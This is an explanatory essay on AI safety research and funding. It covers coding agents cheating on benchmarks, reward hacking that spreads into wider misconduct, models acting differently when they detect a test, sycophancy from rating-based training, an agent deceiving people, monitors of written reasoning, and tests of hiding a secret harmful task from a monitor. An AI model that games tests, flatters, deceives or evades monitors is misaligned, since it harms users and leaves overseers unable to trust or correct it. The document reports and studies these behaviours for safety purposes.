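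Ferreira and colleagues conclude that losing the readable text does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. That is a fair reading of the mathematics results, but their experiment was an easy test. The model had only about a billion weights, and they had trained it to rely on hints. They could also label every case for the probe by running the question again without the hint. Nobody has such labels for unanticipated kinds of misconduct, whereas a person reading plain text might still notice something odd. The latent models also solved fewer of the mathematics problems, about 56 per cent against 62.

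### How often coding agents cheat

Programming agents can behave much like the boat that circled in the lagoon. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a function's description might require the answer 2 while the test required 3. The agents were told to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so an honest agent fails every task and any pass counts as cheating.

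GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent in a set of small, self-contained problems. On another set of small problems, it cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions but 1 per cent under strict ones. On a second set from real projects, giving it a way to stop and ask for human help reduced cheating from 54 to 9 per cent. This option reduced cheating much less in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made honest performance worse. AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on small problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the realistic projects, which are closer to what customers buy.

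Later measurements show the problem continued into 2026. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to build an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. Some of this gap probably comes from ordinary bad programming, since features that work separately can fail together without any cheating.

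Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found clearer evidence of intent. When given 20 difficult tasks in a sealed environment that did not contain the answers, nearly every model searched for an answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui had chosen tasks hard enough to provoke this, and some of the searching could have been innocent exploration, so the study does not show how often models do this in everyday work. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that accidentally leaked their answers. If so, suppliers who built those environments carelessly are partly to blame, and checking the environments more thoroughly would help.

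By December 2026, cheating rates varied widely between developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran each model five times through variants of 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. All these models belong to the same paradigm, so high rates of cheating are evidently avoidable within it.

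Low cheating rates need some caution, because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, which it did in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt mentioned that the environment was measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The results come from a few days' work on one environment, as peralice says. They suggest that the newer model does cheat less, but also that official tests may exaggerate the improvement.

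### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

A coding agent that cheats on a test mostly wastes its customer's money. Researchers are more worried that learning to cheat could change how a model behaves in other situations.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model by RL on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and gave it hints about how to pass them dishonestly. They then tested it in situations unrelated to programming, including some in which it could harm a person to protect or expand its own position. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Every run used RL, so the increase came from the rewards for cheating, and RL with sound tests may be much less dangerous than Brandes fears.

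A surprisingly simple remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. A plausible explanation is that people write about cheating as a sign of bad character, so a model rewarded for forbidden cheating shifts towards bad character in general, while a model with permission does not. On this view, the human concepts that are supposed to make language models safer also help misconduct to spread. An agent that had only played Go would have no notion of bad character to generalise from.

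The remedy is unreliable. Before RL, Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model that cheating was acceptable by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents. Its answers then reflected that view, but after RL it behaved worse than models without this training. Another research group found no measurable benefit from the permissive prompt in the models it tested.

How far cheating spreads also varies between experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a version of GPT-4o that learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0 per cent on the main measure of misconduct, though it showed some misbehaviour in other tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which training on harmless tricks led to new tricks and only in some cases to wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny's model ended up cheating almost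 every time, far more than a commercial developer would tolerate. Their result shows that the effect exists but probably exaggerates its size in products.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles whenever breaking them earns more reward than obeying them, even after penalties from an imperfect monitor. In its *System Card* (2026), published in September for two new Claude models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

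### Flattery and what users like

Consumers have influenced the behaviour of language models differently from programmers. Many people like replies that agree with them, and developers have trained chatbots on people's preferences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who are otherwise optimistic about language models, cite research showing that models trained this way tend to adjust their answers to fit the user's likely views.

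A small preference can have a large effect. The network trained on people's rankings gives each reply a score, such that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a flattering comment on their business plan to a candid one. The flattering comment then scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If training runs to completion, it multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.41/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that flattered half the time before training would then flatter 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of people preferred candour.

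OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Trials with users had looked good, and OpenAI had released the update despite doubts from some of its testers.

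Flattery is also hard to detect. In OpenAI's tests of written reasoning, monitors did very badly on Scruples, a task about whether a model changes its moral judgement to please the user. Perhaps models write out their reasoning about a hint in a mathematics problem but agree with a user without writing any.

The tendency to flatter users comes more from the market than from the paradigm. A program that plays Go has no user to please, but a general agent trained on customer ratings would have the same incentive to flatter, whatever its design. A developer with different funders or customers could also train a language model without such ratings. Programmers who use the models partly limit the problem, since flattery doesn't make code run, but their tests reward cheating instead.

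### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, helped invent the training on human feedback that ChatGPT relies on. In Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". In an interview the same month, he put the risk over the next year at about 10 per cent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

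Part of Christiano's reasoning, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards an AI for high scores and does not teach it to care about helping people. One of his examples was a safety test earlier in the year, in which a Claude agent deceived people who stood in the way of its task. He told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

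These percentages are one expert's judgement, as Carlsmith's were, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. The expert's argument about scores is easier to assess, because the experiments on cheating support it. It applies to any system trained on graded results, including a self-taught agent, which would lack even a language model's knowledge of what people meant. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on RL, but it gives little reason to prefer one of the paradigms that lost.

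Christiano's other main worries are speed and security. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, if a laboratory saw its models going wrong, slowing down would be too risky, because a thief could continue the work. A symbolic program that made its owner as rich as Anthropic would also attract thieves and rivals.

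### The paradigm or the race

One way to separate the effects is to imagine a patient patron developing the same language models with no customers or rivals. The networks would still be opaque, and RL would still reward exploiting any loophole in a test. But the patron could spend months searching each training environment for loopholes, could accept slower and more expensive models for readable reasoning, and would have no reason to train on users' ratings. The gap between developers in Gray Swan's tests shows how much improvement is possible without a new paradigm.

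*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* counts the need for enormous amounts of computing as a safety advantage, because it limits how many groups can compete and how fast they can move. If a clever algorithm on a cheap machine were enough, progress would be harder to predict and far more people could compete. One reply accepts the technical argument but objects that laboratories working at a "breakneck pace" could get even an easy safety problem wrong. Customers and investors also keep paying for larger training runs, so the need for computing has kept out small competitors without slowing the largest ones.

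A language model is probably safer than an equally capable agent that learned everything by trial and error, because it can take instructions in words and its written reasoning still gives monitors useful evidence. That advantage shrinks if developers rely more on RL with faulty tests or stop using readable text. Whether language models are safer than symbolic AI remains unknown, because no funder or customer ever got a symbolic system to the level of ability at which its readable rules would have mattered most.

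## Attempts by funders to steer toward safer designs

DARPA wanted more accurate transcripts, and Microsoft wanted to catch up with Google. Like most of the funders in these cases, they were not choosing between safe and dangerous kinds of AI. In the past ten years, however, a few governments, foundations and investors have funded AI that people could check more easily, or that would have no aims of its own. Their results so far are modest, and the British government has dropped part of its plan because language models improved faster than it expected.

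### Differential technology development

Most of these programmes are based on differential technology development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a feasible technology, but thought people could influence how fast different technologies developed and perhaps which came first.

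Suppose AI that can break into most software will exist in three years, and tools that can prove software secure will exist in six. People will be exposed for the three years in between. A grant that brings the tools forward by two years would cut the exposure to one year without delaying anything. But the same research might also bring the dangerous AI forward by a year, which would leave two years of exposure and halve the grant's benefit.

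A funder who wants safer AI can pay for a new kind of system whose structure makes it safer, or pay people to study and correct the kind companies already sell. A new design has to compete with language models for customers. Safety research on language models avoids that problem, but researchers have to work with networks that nobody fully understands.

### ARIA's mathematical guarantees

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, started its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and has given it £59 million. ARIA wrote in an early version of its page *Safeguarded AI* that very little research had gone into methods that give quantitative safety guarantees.

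ARIA's method needs a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI will affect, a specification of what must not happen, and a proof that a computer can check.

- World model: each hour the pump adds at most 3 metres, and the town uses between 1 and 2 metres.
- Specification: the level must never exceed 10 metres.
- Proof: a simple lock lets the AI pump only when the level is 8 metres or lower. The highest level an hour later is then 8 + 3 − 1 = 10. Above 8 metres the pump is off, so the level falls.

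If the tank's level starts at or below 10 metres, the tank can never overflow, whatever the AI decides. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, points out in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that checking such a proof can take far less work than finding it. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, and a small trusted program can check it.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the town uses no water one night, the level could reach 8 + 3 − 0 = 11 metres, and the tank would overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. ARIA also had power grids and clinical trials in mind, which are harder to model than a tank.

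ARIA originally hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an action through once it has a valid proof. It set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for the machine learning this would need. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the call for proposals, which sought a single team to lead the work.

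ARIA cancelled that call in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought companies would soon produce most of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for. He told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the call immediately.

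ARIA then dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that fast progress had disproved an assumption behind those projects, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, mainly by using AI agents to prove that important software is secure. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight such projects, including one to protect code on millions of Android devices.

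The change made sense because ARIA would have spent £18 million competing with companies that spend billions, and the tools it kept are useful whoever makes the best model. Earlier DARPA research had produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks, even on a manned helicopter, but writing the proofs took too much human work for large systems. Still, ARIA has moved from changing how powerful AI is used to limiting the damage it can do. The programme ends in 2027 and has so far produced mostly theory, tools and early trials. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and is testing its models with industrial partners.

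The tools could also speed up AI development. Dalrymple said that AI companies were eager for new training tasks and could use ARIA's. Cheating would be much harder with proofs than with tests, because a proof has to cover every case and tests cover only some. Training on proofs could reduce reward hacking in coding agents and also make them more capable.

### LawZero and an AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of CIFAR's neural network programme, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls "Scientist AI". It started with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

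LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that today's models learn to imitate people and then to win approval, and that either kind of training could give them aims nobody intended. Scientist AI would only estimate how likely things are, and would learn to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If it reads a post claiming that the Moon landings were faked, it should try to explain why someone wrote that, whereas a language model learns to write similar posts.

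LawZero also wants to remove any incentive to influence events. Even a system that only makes forecasts can acquire one. Suppose depositors read an AI's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If it forecasts 5 per cent, they stay calm and the bank fails 5 per cent of the time. If it forecasts 99 per cent, they panic and the bank fails 99 per cent of the time. A common penalty for a forecast is −ln(probability given to what happened), which gives these averages:

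- Calm forecast: 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.20
- Alarming forecast: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.06

Training on these results would teach the AI to cause panics. LawZero's training method therefore rewards the AI only for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence, never for the real-world consequences of its answers.

In July 2026 Bengio's team published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and the training penalises the resulting inaccuracy. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of it. The omission of agents matters most commercially, because customers are paying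 for them. LawZero is now researching agents too.

Its first product will probably be more modest. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if the chance is too high. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A guardrail that blocks 9 of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones would stop about 100 harmless actions a day. A bank might accept that many false alarms, but many programmers would switch the guardrail off.

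In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million), according to LawZero (2026). The governments had reasons besides safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), from that February, mentions LawZero as a possible partner in an alliance meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, as saying the money would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that AI is built safely. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and use computers in Canada.

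National standing was also one reason Japan funded its Fifth Generation project, and it may make support for LawZero more durable than concern about safety alone would. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but two governments are now its largest known funders.

### DARPA's explainable AI

DARPA took a less radical approach with its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded about a dozen teams. The agency wanted soldiers and analysts to understand AI well enough to know when to trust it. Some teams changed neural networks so that they produced explanations, others used models with a more readable structure, and others inferred a network's behaviour without examining its internals.

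David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and three colleagues reviewed the results in 2021. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Complicated explanations could make their work worse by giving them more to think about. The programme produced useful software and better ways to test explanations, but it did not produce a readable design that replaced ordinary neural networks.

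Models' written reasoning later gave overseers a new source of evidence. It became common because it improved answers and helped sell products, an advantage that no explainability grant had given a new design.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had helped win the ImageNet contest and had been OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners in June 2024. They told potential backers that the company would not sell products while it worked on its single goal of building safe superintelligence. They wrote that "our team, investors, and business model" were all aligned with that goal, and promised no distraction from "product cycles" (Fortune, 2024).

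SSI is the best-funded of these attempts. It raised $1 billion in 2024 and later $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). *Ilya Wins a Big Bet from Jensen Huang* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, cites press reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion. It also cites PitchBook's count that SSI had already raised $7 billion, more than twice the total of the two earlier rounds the article describes.

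Nobody outside SSI can judge whether its design is safer, because the company keeps its research secret. The pledge about products may not last. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a launch might be close. *Investment from Nvidia and a Launch Date* (Gilad, 2026), in the newspaper's Hebrew edition, reported that the product is meant to overcome the limited memory of current models and adapt to each user in real time. Customers would like that, but a model that keeps changing after its release may be harder to test beforehand, so it isn't obviously a step towards safety.

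A commentary in The Information argued that SSI's backers should treat their investment as a donation, because the founders showed little interest in revenue. But venture funds invest other people's money and expect a return. They can wait years for it, as Google did with DeepMind, but most will eventually want SSI to sell something. Nvidia has less need to predict which laboratory will succeed, because both SSI and LawZero need chips. On the day it invested in SSI, it also gave computing power to LawZero (2026).

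### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, mostly pays for work on the dominant paradigm. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and related training in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

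Its largest AI safety grant, of up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. It says $108 million is certain, while the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. It will use AI to help with mathematical theory and run small and medium-sized experiments, but "no large training runs", so it is not trying to build a rival to the leading models.

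Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, is due to get more than $70 million from the foundation over two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years to measure AI progress. The foundation also approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after its first conversation with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

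Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because AI might transform society within a few years. That belief probably also explains what it funds, because a new paradigm would take years to catch up, while research on language models could affect the next model. It has also supported other ideas, as one of LawZero's first donors. When a commenter on *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* accused Coefficient Giving of avoiding anything that could make a real difference, the person who had handled Resolution's grant replied that the foundation was glad Resolution had hired a team for "agent foundations", mathematical research on goals and reasoning that does not depend on any one kind of AI.

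### How small the sums are

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised about $50 million an hour. The last column of the table shows how long they took, at that rate, to raise as much as each programme received.

| Programme | What the money supports | Sum | Time for OpenAI and Anthropic to raise as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Tools for proving that systems are safe | £59 million | 1.6 hours |
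| Resolution | Alignment theory and experiments | Up to $160 million | 3 hours |
| LawZero, 2026 award | A predictor without goals | Up to C$300 million | 4 hours |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Mostly safety work on existing AI | Over $1 billion expected | 20 hours |
| Safe Superintelligence | An undisclosed design | $7 billion before Nvidia's stake | 6 days |

Coefficient Giving expects to commit about as much to AI safety in 2026 as Anthropic reportedly considered spending on training environments in a year. Earlier safety grants were smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one round that divided a little over $5 million among 11 groups. The research group FAR.AI announced that several funders had together committed more than $30 million for 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

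A small grant can still matter if it sustains work on an unpopular idea until conditions suit it, as CIFAR's did, or if others can copy the result cheaply. If a $5 million project finds a training method that makes models more honest at no extra cost, every developer can use it, and the researchers don't have to train a large model themselves. The same applies to an open-source proof checker or a better way to measure cheating.

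Small grants are much less likely to produce a replacement for the leading paradigm. LawZero can test its theory on small models with its current funding, but a Scientist AI that competed with Claude or ChatGPT would probably need a similar amount of computing power. This is a good reason to start with a guardrail, which only has to evaluate other models' actions.

Resolution expects a wave of new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich when Anthropic went public. Because these donors would owe their wealth to language models and often know them well, they may prefer to make language models safer than to fund a replacement.

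### Conditions on investment and purchasing

Investors, as well as grant-makers, can influence a design by attaching conditions to their money. According to Altman, Microsoft pressed OpenAI for revenue. It could instead have asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable or to let outsiders test them. Such conditions work only if the developer needs that investor. A developer that can raise billions in a month can find a less demanding one, so a single cautious fund has little power over Anthropic but might have a good deal over a start-up.

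Public funders can attach simple conditions to their money. ARIA requires most of the tools it funds to be open source or freely licensed, so that anyone can inspect and reuse them. Canada and Germany could ask LawZero to publish its safety tests on similar terms, and they would have more influence over it than over any large developer.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order covered models' answers, not their architecture, but an agency could also use its contracts to require readable reasoning or a proof for critical software. The US Navy had great influence over reactors partly because it was the first important customer. Companies and individual users, by contrast, already buy language models in huge numbers, so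 a government's purchases probably matter more in defence, health care and power supply than in the market as a whole.

Insurance may give more companies a financial reason to buy safer AI. According to Patriquin, major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If they offered cheaper cover to companies that used an independently tested guardrail, LawZero could sell its guardrail even to customers who do not care which paradigm wins.

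### Rules about architecture

Leading developers have suggested a mild rule through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) advises developers to prefer, "all else equal", designs that must write out long reasoning as text, until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal numbers. The Forum also advises against training a model's reasoning to "look nice", because this could teach the model to hide its real reasons.

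The words "all else equal" greatly weaken the advice, because the appeal of latent reasoning is that it costs less to run. The brief's example is a developer rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. It does not cover a change that would halve the cost, and it allows other considerations to override its recommendations.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) would let companies choose their designs but make them report what they had chosen. Its main measure, which comes from Google DeepMind, is opaque serial depth, the longest chain of sequential computing steps a model can take without producing any readable text.

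Suppose a language model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It can take about 100 steps in a row before it has to write a token, so its opaque serial depth is about 100. If it fed its internal numbers back into itself 1,000 times instead of writing tokens, the depth would be 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, and a monitor would have no written reasoning to read.

Redwood wants outside evaluators to verify these figures for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models a company uses only internally. The evaluators could interview employees instead of seeing the design itself, and employees would have a way to report false claims. Redwood chose this early stage partly because a company loses less by abandoning a half-developed design than a finished one.

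Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against readability, and regularly share tests of whether their models can hide misbehaviour from a monitor. In these tests, researchers give the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then try to get it to do both without being caught. They might start with a simple instruction and then train the model to evade the monitor.

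Depth is only a rough guide, because agents could communicate out of sight by passing each other internal numbers, with little effect on the measured depth. But a numerical limit is easier to put into a contract than a preference. For instance, an investor or government agency could refuse to pay for models whose depth was more than ten times that of a named public model.

### What could go wrong

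A funder can choose the wrong design. In *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, Carchidi urges the US government to invest in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, arguing that systems that only learn from data have limits that more computing cannot overcome. Carchidi compares today's confidence in those systems to DARPA's confidence in expert systems in 1983. The warning is fair, but it applies to neuro-symbolic AI too, which has yet to match language models as a general system. Carchidi's argument also relies partly on language models being weak at reasoning and long tasks, and they have become much better at both since it was written.

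Safety is harder to judge than performance, because the worst failures may appear only in systems more capable than any a funder can test. LawZero's proof might rest on an assumption that fails in practice. Readable reasoning might become less informative as models improve, and a rule protecting it would then add costs without making anyone safer. Funding several designs and testing their assumptions early would reduce this risk, but it would spread small sums even more thinly.

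A safer design may also do less of what customers want. Suppose an ordinary agent completes a $300 task 80 per cent of the time and a safer one 70 per cent, while each costs $35 to run and check.

| | Ordinary agent | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's expected gain | $205 | $175 |
| Expected harm to other people | $100 | $50 |
| Gain minus harm | $105 | $125 |

The safer agent is better overall, but the customer loses $30 a task by choosing it. A grant to its developer doesn't change that unless it funds research that closes the performance gap. Making customers pay for the harm would change it immediately. LawZero argues that its design avoids this conflict because honesty makes a predictor both more accurate and safer. That is plausible for forecasts, but nobody has shown it for agents that have to get work done.

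Even if one developer accepts a slower or more expensive design, competitors may not. Similarly, ARIA lost confidence in its gatekeeper plan because the plan needed countries to agree before the most powerful systems were in use. The Forum's advice has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If one company switched to latent reasoning and cut its prices, the others would be under pressure to copy it. Redwood's reports would not prevent this, but they would let other companies, customers and governments learn about the design while it was still a prototype.
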